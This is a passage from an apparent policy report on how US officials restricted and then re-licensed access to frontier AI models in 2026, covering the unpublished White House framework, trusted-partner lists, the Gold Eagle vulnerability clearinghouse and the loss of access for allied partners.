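| Ability to cut off access | Anthropic used it within hours |
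| Monitoring and logs | Anthropic cited its 30-day retention rule, with no public sign that officials checked any records |
| Customers' choice of individual users | No public sign that officials examined it |
| Insider controls and stolen accounts | No public sign that officials examined them |

The April leak of Mythos Preview, itself a failure of restricted access, makes the gaps harder to understand. Neither Anthropic's statements nor the quoted parts of Lutnick's letters mention it. Officials took two models off the market over a jailbreak that, according to Anthropic's evidence, gave attackers nothing new. They then allowed every foreign employee of more than 100 institutions to use the stronger model, with no reported requirement to check those employees first.

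Lutnick's finding of "appropriate safeguards" therefore suggests that officials will accept a restricted model when they know the customers' names and can change the list. It is weak evidence that Anthropic's vetting, logs or insider controls worked.

### Licensing without rules

Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the government's approach a "backdoor licensing regime". Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, objected that political appointees were choosing who got the newest models with "No law. No process. No oversight." The criticism was bipartisan. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentator argued that the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had confirmed their earlier prediction that the voluntary order would become compulsory preapproval in practice.

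*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a think tank, makes the fullest version of the case. Conner argues that OpenAI's cooperation was voluntary in name only, because the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. He also describes a hypothetical in which officials secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democratic National Committee. Without public criteria or a right to an explanation, the party left out might never learn why.

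Some evidence supports the milder view that OpenAI cooperated willingly. A source told Axios that the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic shut down its models. OpenAI could still have taken the request more seriously after 12 June.

Some observers suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic for refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, recounts that Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models in February and that the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk in March. The restriction on GPT-5.6 two weeks after the directive counts against this explanation, because OpenAI had no such quarrel with the administration. Punishment is still possible, since OpenAI received a request while Anthropic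 received a legal order.

Anthropic had also given officials reasons to worry with its warnings about Mythos Preview, which they could hardly ignore when a related model went on general sale. As the security researcher Peter Girnus put it, "eventually a government takes you at your word." Leicht's August essay, *Locked Down*, describes the government's moves as "neither Machiavellian nor malicious" and blames scrambling officials. The speed of events fits that description. Commerce imposed the controls three days after the models' release, abandoned the nationality rule for listed employers two weeks later, and withdrew all the controls four days after that.

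The government and the companies agree on more than the dispute suggests. Anthropic wrote on the night of the ban that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Conner accepts that another administration might legitimately have restricted Mythos, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Such a law could let officials suspend a model immediately but require them to give written reasons within days. It would have allowed the June directive while giving Anthropic and its customers a way to challenge it.

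Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that Anthropic was preparing to go public and that open hostility with the administration could have interfered with that. The company's later cooperation therefore does not show that it came to agree with the government.

### The framework nobody could read

Companies had reason to hope that the voluntary framework, due in early August, would replace the improvised lists with rules. In July, *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (The News International, 2026) cited a *Financial Times* report that the new standards would clarify who could have access.

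On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was complete but would not say what it contained (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day officials reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies and told them the White House did not plan to publish it. Only a select group of companies would know the details, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

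Keeping the test secret is easier to defend than keeping the procedure secret. According to The Next Web, the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but the framework is merely unpublished. The government could publish the steps a company must follow, or how it can become a trusted partner, without revealing how the NSA measures hacking ability. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that developers who had not been briefed might stay out of a voluntary scheme because they knew too little about it.

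Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported some of the framework's leaked contents. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, does not clearly define "state-of-the-art", and leaves out open models. Officials may have left them out because they thought it pointless to invite Chinese developers into a voluntary American scheme. But this exclusion could also let an American company publish a model's weights without review, even though a published model, unlike a closed one, cannot be recalled.

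The list of trusted partners was just as obscure. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry did not know who was on it. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported that membership was highly sought after, but that people outside the administration did not know the rules for joining.

The White House added another voluntary agreement at the end of September, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" that promises independent audits and "robust internal controls". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. Audits of internal controls could cover the vetting and insider safeguards that officials had apparently passed over in June, if auditors choose to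 include them.

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's second article, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), set out its gaps. Even so, part of the government's role had become routine by December, when it was jointly reviewing applications for Anthropic's Specialized Access. Those applicants can at least read what evidence Anthropic wants, but the trusted partner programme has offered them no such guidance.

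### Gold Eagle

The executive order also called for a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. The administration launched it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. If it works, fixes should reach users sooner, and the argument for trusted access depends on that.

Without coordination, ten approved companies might all scan the same widely used program and send its volunteer maintainers ten reports of the same flaw. Gold Eagle is meant to take in reports from industry and government, reduce duplicate scanning, confirm that flaws are real and decide which to repair first. The White House (2026) said at the launch that the work of receiving and ranking reports had already begun. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had promised to take part, as one of its commitments after the return of Fable 5.

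Gold Eagle can't order a company to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration had not named an agency to run it day to day or explained how it would protect sensitive data. By September the Treasury and CISA were among the agencies managing it, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a law firm's summary.

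Data protection matters because a central list of confirmed but unrepaired flaws in American banks and power companies would be worth more to a spy than most stolen AI accounts. Legal risk may also make companies hesitate to submit flaws. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that a bank that submits its flaws could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. If banks hold back as a result, Gold Eagle will learn less about the flaws that matter most to their customers.

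Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought that the government's promises were overblown but that the programme could still help organisations decide what to repair first. The best test of both the programme and trusted access is how many repairs reach users and how quickly.

### Allies who lost access

The directive barred all of Glasswing's foreign partners from Mythos 5 ten days after the project expanded abroad, and the list of 26 June restored access only to US institutions. Foreign partners may have kept the older Mythos Preview, since Anthropic wrote that the directive did not affect its other models. But Axios reported that losing the new models had hampered allies' cyber defences, and Semafor reported that European and other allied officials were frustrated that they now depended on decisions in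 Washington.

US officials have reason to worry about diversion, since a foreign company may have owners, suppliers or staff whom they cannot easily investigate. But barring every foreigner was a crude response, because it applied the same ban to a British hospital as to a Chinese intelligence agency.

The directive affected foreign testers as well as foreign customers. Britain's AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The ban covered foreign governments, so as written it also applied to AISI, just when Anthropic needed outside experts to judge whether the reported jailbreak was serious.

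The United States could give allies access without opening it to everyone. An allied government could vouch for organisations on its territory, check their ownership and investigate misuse. American officials could then approve countries instead of hundreds of companies. That would require a published agreement about who checks what. As of October, Conner was still asking whether the unpublished framework allowed developers to share covered models with foreign governments. If it does not, a body such as the UK institute may be unable to test a model before its release.
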